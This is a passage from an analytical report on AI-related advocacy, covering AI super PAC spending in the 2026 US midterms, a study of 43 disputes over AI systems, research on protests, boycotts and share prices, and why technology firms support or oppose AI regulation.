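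Leading the Future's choices were similar. It mostly backed general election candidates in safe seats, and most of its candidates in close races lost. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The share rose slightly in the last days, since the final $4.8 million for Graham alone is 6 per cent of the $79 million total.

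The date of the count also matters, because most of the 11 races in which Public First had backed candidates by July were primaries. It had lost only Bores's, a 91 per cent success rate. Money probably has more effect in a primary, where voters can't choose by party and often don't know the candidates. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina win a primary that Bloomberg describes as close. Her win is better evidence of influence than a win in November would be, though it is only one race.

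Observers attributed the retreat from close races to AI's unpopularity. Leading the Future said that primaries gave it better value. That is plausible but doesn't explain why the network then spent on safe seats. Bloomberg suggests that a donor may gain access even to members who would have won anyway, which helps it block or weaken a bill.

Leading the Future wants Congress to avoid strict federal AI rules and to override state AI laws. Blocking bills would achieve only the first goal, because Congress would have to pass a law to override the states. Some of the winning candidates it supported may also not vote the way it wants. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, called for "federal guardrails" after his victory and said that AI could "destroy our kids".

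### The exit polls and the Democratic wave

In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites a poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, but voters could name several major factors, and the question did not separate concern about AI from concern about data centres. In CBS News exit polls, about nine in ten said government corruption was a major factor, and nearly as many said so about the cost of living. When the pollsters asked for the single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

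Voters were also punishing the party in power. Sen's *US midterm elections* reports that President Trump's approval stood at 38 per cent and that about six in ten voters told an Associated Press poll the war with Iran was a mistake. Democrats gained nine Senate seats and won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*. Trump's super PAC spent $471 million in 2026 but couldn't prevent the Republican losses.

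Carson of Public First said that Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". That position may have hurt her, in a state Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. But if candidates' positions on AI had decided the election, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done much better than those backed by Leading the Future. Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates.

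Ballot measures are a better test of opinion because they have no party label. Voters chose restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41, by Stan's count. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Even so, the results leave little doubt that data centres were unpopular.

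### Hidden vendors and hidden donors

In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, accused Think Big and American Mission of hiding whom they paid. Each had sent about 95 per cent or more of its spending to a single company. Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025, had mail-centre addresses in Nevada and had no websites. American Mission's company supposedly covered everything from television ads to text messages and banking fees. A super PAC must report who receives its money, and the watchdog argues that a company that only passes payments on doesn't count as the recipient. By late October the two companies had received $38.7 million. Leading the Future says its methods are legal, and the FEC has too few members to rule on the complaint.

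On the other side, the public lacks a full list of Public First Action's donors. It knows about Anthropic's $40 million because Anthropic announced it. The first reports were misleading. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the February gift as money to back candidates, but Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its gifts may be used to influence the election of any candidate.

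Anthropic's donations can't pay for campaign ads, but they let Public First Action spend more of its other donors' money on them. Lawyers usually take the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s electoral work to mean less than half of its spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Public First Action had raised $80 million before Anthropic's second gift, so its total was probably at least $100 million by the end of July. That total, including $40 million from Anthropic, would allow just under $50 million of electoral spending, compared with just under $30 million if the group had only the other $60 million.

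In a poll that Guardrails Alliance paid for, about three quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. Most voters would never know, because the ads rarely mention AI. The Democratic Party has since decided that presidential candidates who want to join its 2028 primary debates must be ready to denounce certain ads from super PACs and 501(c)(4)s. Ads that discuss only a policy are exempt.

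### Whether Public First is civil society

Public First Action and Build American AI both belong to civil society by legal form, since neither is part of the state or run for profit. But legal form is a poor guide here, as it is with trade associations. Few people would call a group with Leading the Future's backers a citizens' movement, and Bloomberg describes both groups' networks as "unabashed promoters of AI" funded mostly by tech money. The networks depend on donors more than members, so it makes more sense to look at who funds them.

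On that test, Leading the Future clearly belongs with the industry. Public First is harder to place. It wants laws that would bind Anthropic, its largest known donor, and it took up demands that groups such as Encode had been making since 2024. But the same laws would bind Anthropic's competitors, some of which would have to change more to comply, and the donors of most of the group's other money are not publicly known. Its campaign is best understood as a company supporting a cause that civil society had started, much as Google did against SOPA, although Anthropic contributed money and Google contributed access to its users.

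Guardrails Alliance has a better claim, though one of its donors is a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. It spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez in California and about as much against the Republican Aaron Flint in Montana, and both lost.

OpenAI's staff may have hurt Leading the Future more than either rival group did. Brockman had planned to give it a second $25 million, but he dropped the plan after employees who wanted stricter regulation objected to its campaign against Bores. The gift would have equaled about a third of what the main committee had raised.

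## What decided the outcomes of these campaigns

Few of the campaigns won everything they asked for, and some later lost what they had won.

| Campaign | Demand | Target | Firms' response | Result | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food in Europe | Keep GM crops and ingredients out | Retailers, governments | Retailers conceded; Monsanto opposed | Shops dropped GM ingredients; five-year moratorium | Partly; a law applying from 2028 exempts some gene-edited plants |
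| SOPA and PIPA | Drop the bills | Congress | Internet firms supported; film and music firms opposed | Bills shelved | Yes |
| Net neutrality | Equal treatment of traffic | FCC | Providers opposed; large websites gave fading support | Rules adopted in 2015 | No, apart from state laws |
| Project Maven | Cancel the contract, renounce warfare technology | Google | Conceded | Contract lapsed; weapons pledge | Google dropped the pledge in 2025 |
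| Project Nimbus | Withdraw from the contract | Google, Amazon | Google dismissed protesters | Contract continued | – |
| 2023 pause letter | Six-month halt to training | AI developers | Mostly silent | No pause | – |
| California safety bills | Safety duties for large developers | Legislature, governor | Most opposed; Anthropic supported the second bill | SB 1047 vetoed; weaker SB 53 signed | So far |
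| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Drop the ban | Congress | Several large firms wanted the ban; Anthropic didn't | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | So far, though new attempts followed |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Keep the nonprofit in control | OpenAI, two attorneys general | Conceded in part, also obstructed | Nonprofit kept formal control | So far |
| Peculiar data centre | Refuse the project | City aldermen | Developer required secrecy | Project stopped | No known reversal |
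| "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools to pace AI | US government | OpenAI and Anthropic supported | No such tools yet | – |
| 2026 elections | Elect supporters of AI rules | Voters | Anthropic funded one side, other tech donors the other | Mixed | Too early to say |

Five of these twelve campaigns opposed something that still needed approval: new GM crops, SOPA, the ban on state laws, OpenAI's restructuring and the data centre in Peculiar. Campaigners got a large part of what they wanted in all five. None of the other seven campaigns has produced a complete and lasting win.

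Campaigners can still lose when a decision needs official approval. The council in Festus approved a data centre in front of hundreds of angry residents, and Congress passed the sex-trafficking bill that EFF opposed. The need for approval also helps companies when campaigners want something new, as the veto of SB 1047 showed.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues compared 43 disputes to find the reasons for such differences. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "sue", and got 296 results. After adding cases from two earlier academic studies and the news, and removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept only cases in which identifiable people took action and made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, which excluded manifestos and general complaints online. They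 stopped collecting cases when further ones added no new kinds of demand, tactic or result.

One researcher coded all 43 cases and wrote a timeline for each, and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first researcher about 12 cases, mostly because they had found evidence that the first had missed. They settled these disagreements by discussion.

Most of the organisations pushed back, usually in more than one way. By a count of the study's table, they defended the AI system as the right choice in 20 cases, making this the most common of the six tactics. In 2020 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called an algorithm for grading school exams "robust" shortly before his government abandoned it. Organisations kept information secret in 16 cases. Houston's school district, for example, said the formula it used to evaluate teachers was a trade secret.

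The organisations denied responsibility in 15 cases and denied or played down the harm in another 15, with some overlap. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about a fare, was "a separate legal entity". Cruise, a self-driving car company, did not tell regulators in its first report that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. In nine cases the organisation tried to restrict who could challenge it or where. Small or slow concessions were the rarest tactic, with about half a dozen cases. Amazon, for instance, appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and kept monitoring them during the appeal.

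These tactics often failed in the end. For example, a tribunal made Air Canada pay the customer. But people had to spend months or years proving something the organisation already knew, and this was hardest on those with the least money.

### Five factors and how they combine

Pi and colleagues found five factors that kept recurring in the disputes:

- Traceable harm. Campaigners did better when they could show who had been hurt and by whose decision. Job applicants who say Workday's screening software discriminated against them had applied to many different employers, and Workday says the employers made the decisions. Their case is still unresolved.
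- A visible coalition. Survivors of deepfake abuse and public interest groups campaigned together for the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025.
- The cost of giving way, and whether an alternative exists. The British government could replace its exam algorithm within days because it already had teachers' assessments.
- Enforcement. Somebody has to be able to make the organisation comply.
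- Framing. The Houston teachers argued that a secret formula denied them a fair chance to challenge their scores, and didn't confine themselves to its accuracy. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't challenge.

According to the study, strength in one factor doesn't make up for weakness in another. It compares two well-documented cases of companies taking data, both with active campaigners. Authors sued Anthropic over pirated books in an American court that could enforce copyright law, and the company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion. European regulators fined Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that collects photographs from the internet, a total of €95.7 million. Clearview has largely avoided paying because it has no office in the EU and no assets there for regulators to seize, and a larger coalition wouldn't have changed that.

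If this is right, the absence of any one factor is enough to make a campaign fail, even when the others are strong. Traceable harm matters most at the beginning of a campaign, and enforcement matters most after a court has ordered a change or a company has promised one.

But some of the study's own cases don't fit such a strict rule. San Francisco's supervisors voted eight to one in 2019 to ban the city's departments from using facial recognition, before the technology was in wide use. Apple dropped a plan to scan users' photographs for images of child abuse before launching the feature. Campaigners in both cases warned of future harm, which under that rule should have been a serious weakness.

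Pi and colleagues give two reasons why the 2023 pause letter failed. It warned of future harm, and it challenged the commercial direction of the whole industry. They code its result as "symbolic or no outcome", as they do for Reichstadter's hunger strike, though they acknowledge that the letter started a wide debate about regulation. They suggest that campaigns like this gather evidence and win procedural safeguards before demanding that a company withdraw a system. The incident reports that SB 53 requires and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic could supply such evidence.

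The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 partly tested this explanation by giving the campaign a factor it had lacked, an actual harm that people could trace to one company. OpenAI paused some training afterwards, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea of pacing. But no outside body could make any developer stop, and the result, though better than in 2023, was well short of a general pause.

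### What the study can't show

The sample leaned towards high-profile disputes and drew on an earlier study of algorithms that organisations had already abandoned. For that reason, the 16 of 43 cases in which the table records an abandoned system or project can't be taken as a success rate.

Pi and colleagues also ran no statistical test, and could hardly have run a convincing one with so few cases. Five factors that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, which leaves an average of fewer than 1.5 cases per combination. The coders also knew how most disputes had ended when they decided which factors had mattered, and it is easier to judge a coalition weak when you know its campaign failed.

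A campaign's recorded outcome also depends on when it is assessed. The study treats Project Maven as settled in 2018 and counts Google's AI Principles as a structural change. An assessment in 2025 would have had to include Google's removal of the pledge on weapons.

The fairest test of the five factors is a case from outside the sample. In OpenAI's restructuring, all five favoured the campaigners, and OpenAI conceded a good deal. The potential loss was specific, since one charity stood to give up control of one company, and campaigners could name who had proposed it. The coalition was large and had well-known supporters. OpenAI had an acceptable alternative, because it could remove the profit caps while leaving the nonprofit formally in charge. Two attorneys general could take it to court. The campaigners also based their complaint on charity law, which the attorneys general had a duty to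 enforce, instead of asking them to judge how dangerous AI was.

European opponents of GM food won more than that without the first factor, traceable harm, since nobody had shown that the food harmed anyone. Many people did fear harm after BSE, but fear depends on publicity and framing, which are already on the list. If the first factor included fear of harm, it would no longer be separate from those two.

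A better explanation is that proof of harm matters less when a decision-maker is being asked to approve something new, or can easily do without the product in question. Supermarkets could buy non-GM soya, and a government that withheld its vote on a new crop didn't have to dismantle anything. The same explanation fits the decisions by San Francisco and Apple. An AI developer asked to pause would have to stop work that is already under way, needs no permit and is expected to bring in most of its money. Campaigners for a pause therefore need much stronger evidence of harm than opponents of GM soya did.

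### Similar demands in four countries

Pi and colleagues say little about the political system in which a campaign takes place, apart from its ability to enforce rules. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt made that system his main subject in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). He compared 1970s campaigns against the building of nuclear power stations in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany to find out why they fared so differently despite making broadly similar arguments.

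He classified each country by how open its political system was and how strong the state's capacity to act was. A political system is open if outside groups can easily get their demands heard, for example through several competing parties, an independent legislature or public hearings. A state has a strong capacity to act if it can carry out its chosen policies without courts or local governments getting in the way.

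| | Strong capacity to act | Weak capacity to act |
|---|---|---|
| Open to outside groups | Sweden: campaigners worked through parties and a referendum, and changed policy | United States: campaigners used hearings and courts, and caused delays and higher costs |
| Closed to outside groups | France: campaigners turned to confrontation, and the programme went ahead almost unchanged | West Germany: campaigners occupied sites and went to court, and caused long delays |

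A state's openness to campaigners affected their tactics, because people who can get a hearing have less reason to occupy a building site. The state's capacity to carry out policy affected the results. Weak states had difficulty both giving campaigners a new energy policy and finishing their own reactors.

Because the comparison has only one country in each of its four categories, any other difference between France and Sweden could also explain their different outcomes. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* used a larger sample, the anti-nuclear movements of 18 industrial countries before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. It found that institutions mattered, along with public opinion, conflict among the elite and how achievable the movement's goals were. Which of these mattered most depended on what the movement demanded.

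Kitschelt's description of the United States still fits the American cases. A bill there has to pass two chambers and get past the president, and a court can strike down the resulting law. This helped the campaigns against SOPA and against the ban on state AI laws, which needed only one of these bodies to refuse. It has hurt supporters of federal AI safety rules, who need all of them to agree.

The theory also suggests that one campaign plan won't suit every country. PauseAI wants an international treaty, so its chapters need to persuade governments that differ widely in how open they are. Emailing legislators is a sensible tactic in Britain or Germany, but would achieve much less in a country where the legislature has no say.

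### Protests and share prices

Brayden King, who studies organisations, and the sociologist Sarah Soule measured how investors react when people protest against a company. They took 342 protests that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990, all against companies with traded shares. For each day they calculated the abnormal return, which is the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain:

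$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

Here $R_t$ is the return on the company's shares on day $t$ and $R_{m,t}$ is the return on the market. King and Soule estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe how the shares normally move with the market, from the 239 days before the period of interest. They then added up the abnormal returns from 20 days before the protest, when news of it might already be spreading, to five days after.

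Shares in the companies targeted by protests fell an average of 1.03 per cent further than expected. Leaving out cases where the company had other important news in the same weeks, such as a merger or a lawsuit, reduced this to 0.40 per cent. A second way of averaging gave a smaller reduction, from 1.53 to 0.96 per cent. The test statistic for the remaining 274 protests was 1.90, just below the 1.96 that researchers usually require. The effect is therefore probably real, but it is small and less certain than the headline figure suggests.

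The issue being protested made a bigger difference. The fall was about 4 percentage points larger for protests over labour issues than for other protests, and about 5.5 points larger for protests over consumer issues. Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further fall of 0.1 points. The number of protesters, the number of groups behind the protest and the presence of a boycott had no clear effect.

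This is mildly encouraging for small movements, since coverage seems to matter more than turnout. However, the average protest in the sample had only about 90 people, so the finding may not apply to marches of 100,000. Newspapers also give more space to serious accusations, so investors may have been reacting to the accusations rather than the coverage.

### Boycotts and concessions

A boycott can lower a company's share price without winning a concession, so King studied how often companies conceded in 133 boycotts that five large American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. The boycotts targeted 177 companies, and about a quarter of the boycotts won some concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Most weren't about technology. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) lists religious grievances as the most common reason,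 at 23 per cent, followed by racial discrimination at 13 per cent.

King (2008) found in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of press coverage, and that coverage had a stronger effect if their reputation had recently declined. The Kellogg School reports that share prices fell by an average of 0.5 per cent after a boycott was announced and by 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage. Formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity supporters brought more coverage. Companies with an excellent reputation received 4.4 times as much coverage as companies outside *Fortune* magazine's ranking of the most admired firms.

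Lost sales seem to matter less. King says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017) that the typical boycott hardly affects revenue, partly because people keep buying what they are used to. But Soule's *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (2021) cites a 4.7 per cent fall in sales after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and $50 million in sales that the clothing company Fruit of the Loom lost in a 2009 boycott over the closure of a Honduran factory.

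The Go Daddy boycott during the SOPA campaign fits these results, since it barely reduced the company's business but changed its position within a day. But the true success rate is probably well below a quarter, because the sample leaves out boycotts that no national newspaper covered. By 2017 King thought boycotts had become so common that companies might do better to "wait it out".

### Whether radicals help moderates

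Groups such as PauseAI worry that people who block doors or damage property will discredit the whole movement. Experiments give some support to both this worry and the opposing view.

In six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had people read about protests that were more or less extreme. Extreme actions, such as blocking a motorway, reduced support for the movement that carried them out. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that such actions can increase support for other groups with the same cause. Across two experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change, people supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a group with radical tactics. The description of the moderate group was identical each time, so it only looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands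 without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

Evidence from a real protest also supports this, though the effect was small. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) used surveys of about 1,400 British people taken before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard of the protest, so other news that week may have contributed to the rise.

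None of these studies was about AI. If their results carry over, Stop AI's blockades may have made Stop AI less popular and PauseAI slightly more popular. PauseAI would benefit only if people could tell the two groups apart, which is difficult when most people have heard of neither. The petrol bomb thrown at Altman's house is unlikely to have helped PauseAI, since the man arrested for it had posted on PauseAI's server.

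### Why cause is hard to establish

Sensible campaigners choose targets that might give way. RAN, for example, started with well-known shops rather than timber companies. If most such campaigns succeed, that may be because RAN chose well, and their success may be a poor guide to how the same tactics would affect other companies. King and Soule found that protesters tended to pick companies that were large, had weak finances or had faced protests before. They adjusted for this statistically and their results barely changed, but such an adjustment can only account for what researchers can measure. It would miss, for example, a campaigner who picked a company after hearing from a friend inside it that its managers were already wavering.

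Decisions also change for reasons that have nothing to do with a campaign. Delaware's review of OpenAI began before the open letter, and SOPA was in trouble before the blackout. Neither side's account settles whether a campaign changed a decision, because companies and officials seldom admit to giving in to pressure and campaigners have to show their donors results.

Success can also be defined in many ways. Kolb points out in *Protest and Opportunities* that a movement's outcomes can include anything from a change in the government's budget to more press coverage. With so many possible outcomes, almost any campaign can claim some success afterwards. The 2023 letter called for a pause in training and failed to stop any, but its supporters can say it put the risk of extinction on the political agenda, which may well be true.

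Two of the more convincing comparisons are between GM potatoes and GM soya within the United States, and between counts of congressional support just before and just after the SOPA blackout.

Campaigners could also produce better evidence themselves. If PauseAI's German chapter listed 80 members of the Bundestag it hadn't yet met and randomly chose 40 to brief first, it could later compare what the two halves said and how they voted. A trial of that size would detect only a large effect, but random selection would rule out the explanation that the chapter had picked the friendliest politicians.

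## Why firms support, ignore or oppose advocacy

In September 2025 Meta called California's SB 53 a positive step. In the same quarter it pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two super PACs of its own, according to Issue One (2025), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. One of them exists partly to fight state AI rules. Meta could praise a mild law that had already passed and still pay to prevent stricter ones.

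### Eight firms on four questions

The table uses the five-point scale to rate each firm against what campaigners wanted on each question. A firm that asked Congress to override state laws therefore counts as opposing the campaign against preemption. The last column covers money for the two AI election networks and similar groups.

| Firm | Slowing AI down | State safety laws | Stopping preemption | Electing supporters of AI rules |
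|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supports pacing (September 2026); opposes a pause (November 2026) | Qualified support for SB 1047 (2024); supported SB 53 (2025) | Supported (June 2025) | Supported, with $40 million that can't go on candidates (2026) |
| OpenAI | Supports pacing (September 2026) | Opposed SB 1047 (2024); praised SB 53 once it was law (2025) | Opposed (March 2025) | Silent as a company; its president and his wife opposed, with $25 million |
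| Google | Silent on the staff letter (July 2026); Hassabis supports pacing (September 2026) | Objected to SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed (June 2025) | No known gift |
| Meta | Opposes (September 2026) | Objected to SB 1047 (2024); praised SB 53 (2025) | Opposed (June 2025) | Opposed, through its own super PACs (2025) |
| Microsoft | Supports pacing, with reservations (September 2026) | No clear position | Opposed (June 2025) | No known gift |
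| xAI | Musk supports pacing (September 2026) | Musk supported SB 1047 (2024); xAI sued Colorado (2026) | No clear position | No known gift |
| Nvidia | Opposes (September 2026) | Opposes new laws in general (September 2026) | Opposed (December 2025) | No known gift |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposes (2023) | Opposed SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed (2025) | Opposed, with $50 million from the firm or its founders |

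*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected most of the statements from September 2026. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to a handful of companies being in charge of it. Marc Andreessen had gone further in a 2023 manifesto, writing that any slowing of AI would cost lives and that letting people die when AI could have saved them was a form of murder.

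The firms' lobbying is better evidence of their position on preemption than their speeches are. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging senators to pass the ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. That framework included a bill that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules.

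The table doesn't include obstruction, though OpenAI's subpoena for Encode's messages about SB 53 would count as an example. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, mentions another possible case, in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

### What the lobbying records show

The companies spend less on lobbying than on elections, but they lobby every year. Andreessen Horowitz registered to lobby for the first time in 2023 and spent $120,000 that summer, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that by 2025 Washington lobbyists were earning almost $130 million a year from AI-related work. Record labels, sports leagues and a pensioners' association also lobby on AI, so not all of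 that money came from technology companies.

The companies that say least about the dangers of AI spend the most on lobbying. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that Meta spent nearly $6 million between April and June 2026, Google's parent company $5.3 million and Microsoft about $3 million. Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, so Meta spent more than those three combined. But Meta and Google also lobby on children's safety, privacy and competition law, and lobbying filings don't break down spending by subject.

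All three smaller spenders set records in the next quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. It also reports that Nvidia calculates its spending under a different legal definition.

Adding up such figures to measure the influence of the industry as a whole is a mistake. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a filing shows what a company discussed but not which side it took. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls between July and September 2026. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, wants looser ones, so some of each company's spending offset the other's.

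The public statements and the spending diverge most clearly at Microsoft and OpenAI. Nadella spoke warmly of pacing, but Microsoft had lobbied to stop states from regulating AI. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it wanted mandatory national safety rules and would keep supporting some state laws. Its president had earlier funded a network that worked to defeat the sponsor of one. He used his own money, so this may show disagreement inside OpenAI more than hypocrisy. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay four months after xAI's lawsuit helped get Colorado's law replaced.

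In mid-September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that no company backing the idea of pacing had named a model it would delay. Anthropic has since delayed a model by six weeks.

### Conviction and commercial exposure

Some executives take a position because they believe it. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that machines more intelligent than people were probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei co-wrote research on AI accidents in 2016, while working at Google.

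A firm's beliefs are easiest to recognise when acting on them costs it money. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of its models, although this put its government business at risk. That refusal is hard to explain without conviction. In the same week, however, the company removed the pledge to pause from its safety policy, so conviction didn't settle every question even at Anthropic.

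Sincere belief can also work against campaigners. Andreessen, for example, seems as sincere as Amodei. *The Closing Window* argues that people who rise to lead AI companies tend to believe in the benefits of building advanced AI and to expect large personal rewards from it.

Firms that oppose a campaign mostly do so because of how much profit they would lose by granting its demand. European supermarkets had less to lose than Monsanto because they could buy other soya, while Monsanto couldn't sell other seed. Nvidia earns its money from companies competing to train larger models, and Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had a stake in the free models that SB 1047 might have discouraged.

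Exposure doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a slowdown, since training more capable models is their business. They may expect to lose little because the slowdown is conditional and may never come. A slowdown that bound everyone might also be good for them.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how two different groups can support the same rule. His example was the laws in parts of the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists wanted these laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to shut for a day. The Baptists gave politicians an argument they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers could quietly support the same politicians without having to meet the Baptists.

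Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" idea to AI in a 2023 essay. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and free models.

A fixed compliance cost weighs more heavily on smaller companies. If complying with a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year, a company earning $500 million spends 0.4 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while one earning $50 billion spends 0.004 per cent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, describes a subtler way to burden competitors, in which large technology firms promote their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that firms with fewer resources or different systems will struggle to comply.

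Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this second method, because Anthropic says the law requires what the company was already doing. But the law exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, so it can't have been meant to put start-ups out of business. If it burdens anyone, it burdens large rivals that published less about safety.

A binding slowdown would benefit the leading companies more than any disclosure rule would. They could keep selling their existing models while spending less on the race to replace them, and companies behind them would find it harder to catch up. This would explain why Meta, which has been trying to catch up, opposes the idea, as does Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips. It doesn't explain Musk's position, since his company is also behind.

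Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September 2026 that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He thought this part of the debate could therefore move quickly.

Yandle's pattern explains why a rule passes, but the rule's merits have to be judged separately. A Sunday closing law may reduce drunkenness whoever profits from it, and an audit may find a dangerous fault in a model even if the company that lobbied for audits also gains. The pattern is a reason to read a rule's details, such as who chooses the auditor and which companies are exempt.

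### Staff, share sales and the threat of stricter law

Staff pressure is a poor explanation for most company responses, but the best one for a few. It fits when Google pulled back from Maven and when OpenAI's president dropped his second $25 million gift, because in both cases the order of events is clear and no other motive is obvious. It doesn't fit Project Nimbus, since Google was willing to lose dozens of employees over it.

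A company that plans to sell shares to the public also has to think about its reputation with investors. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) links the two companies' record lobbying to their planned stock market listings as well as the midterms. Investors want growth, which gives a company a reason to avoid any talk of slowing down. But American law also requires a company that offers shares to the public to disclose the serious risks it knows about, and shareholders can sue if it doesn't. A warning about catastrophe in a share prospectus may therefore reflect legal caution.

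In any case, this explanation fits OpenAI poorly. In an interview released on the day he agreed with Amodei, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A company trying to impress investors before a share sale wouldn't normally postpone it, although Altman may have had other reasons for the delay.

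Some companies make the changes advocates want because they hope to avoid stricter laws. In a 2000 study, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that American factories reduced their toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. They argued that companies cleaned up voluntarily where new regulation looked most likely, because doing so cost less than complying with a new law.

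The events of September 2026 look similar. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety before growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Members of Congress were asking the House speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. They included Meta and Nvidia, and neither company's views on pacing nor its commercial interests would have led it to sign unless it expected something worse.

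Companies have also offered cooperation in exchange for lighter rules. In March 2025, according to Exame, OpenAI proposed working with the US government in return for regulatory relief. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises both such offers and the argument that competition with China leaves no room for regulation.

A weak federal law can serve the same purpose as a voluntary promise if it replaces stronger state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, told Gizmodo that the federal draft of June 2026 "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". TechNet, a lobby group of technology executives, called the draft a constructive starting point. The bill that followed would make frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois a federal matter, according to the office of one of its authors. Companies that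 supported those state laws would then have helped to create laws they could give up in exchange for a federal one.

### When silence is the cheapest answer

Baron and Diermeier's inequality assumes that the group can carry out its threat. Usually it can't be sure of doing so. If $q$ is the probability that it succeeds, and the group offers no reward, a firm that thinks only of profit will ignore the demand as long as

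$$q\,h < \pi(x_0) - \pi(x_D)$$

Suppose that changing a practice would cost a company $10 million and that a successful boycott would cost it $50 million. If the boycott has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, its expected cost is $5 million, and the company does better to ignore it. If the chance is 30 per cent, the expected cost is $15 million, and the company should concede.

Silence also helps to keep $q$ low. King found that press coverage made concessions more likely, and a chief executive who answers a small group gives reporters a story. A refusal gives campaigners a statement to quote, and a concession invites larger threats from other groups. Silence is the least risky response, which is presumably why most developers never answered the 2023 pause letter.

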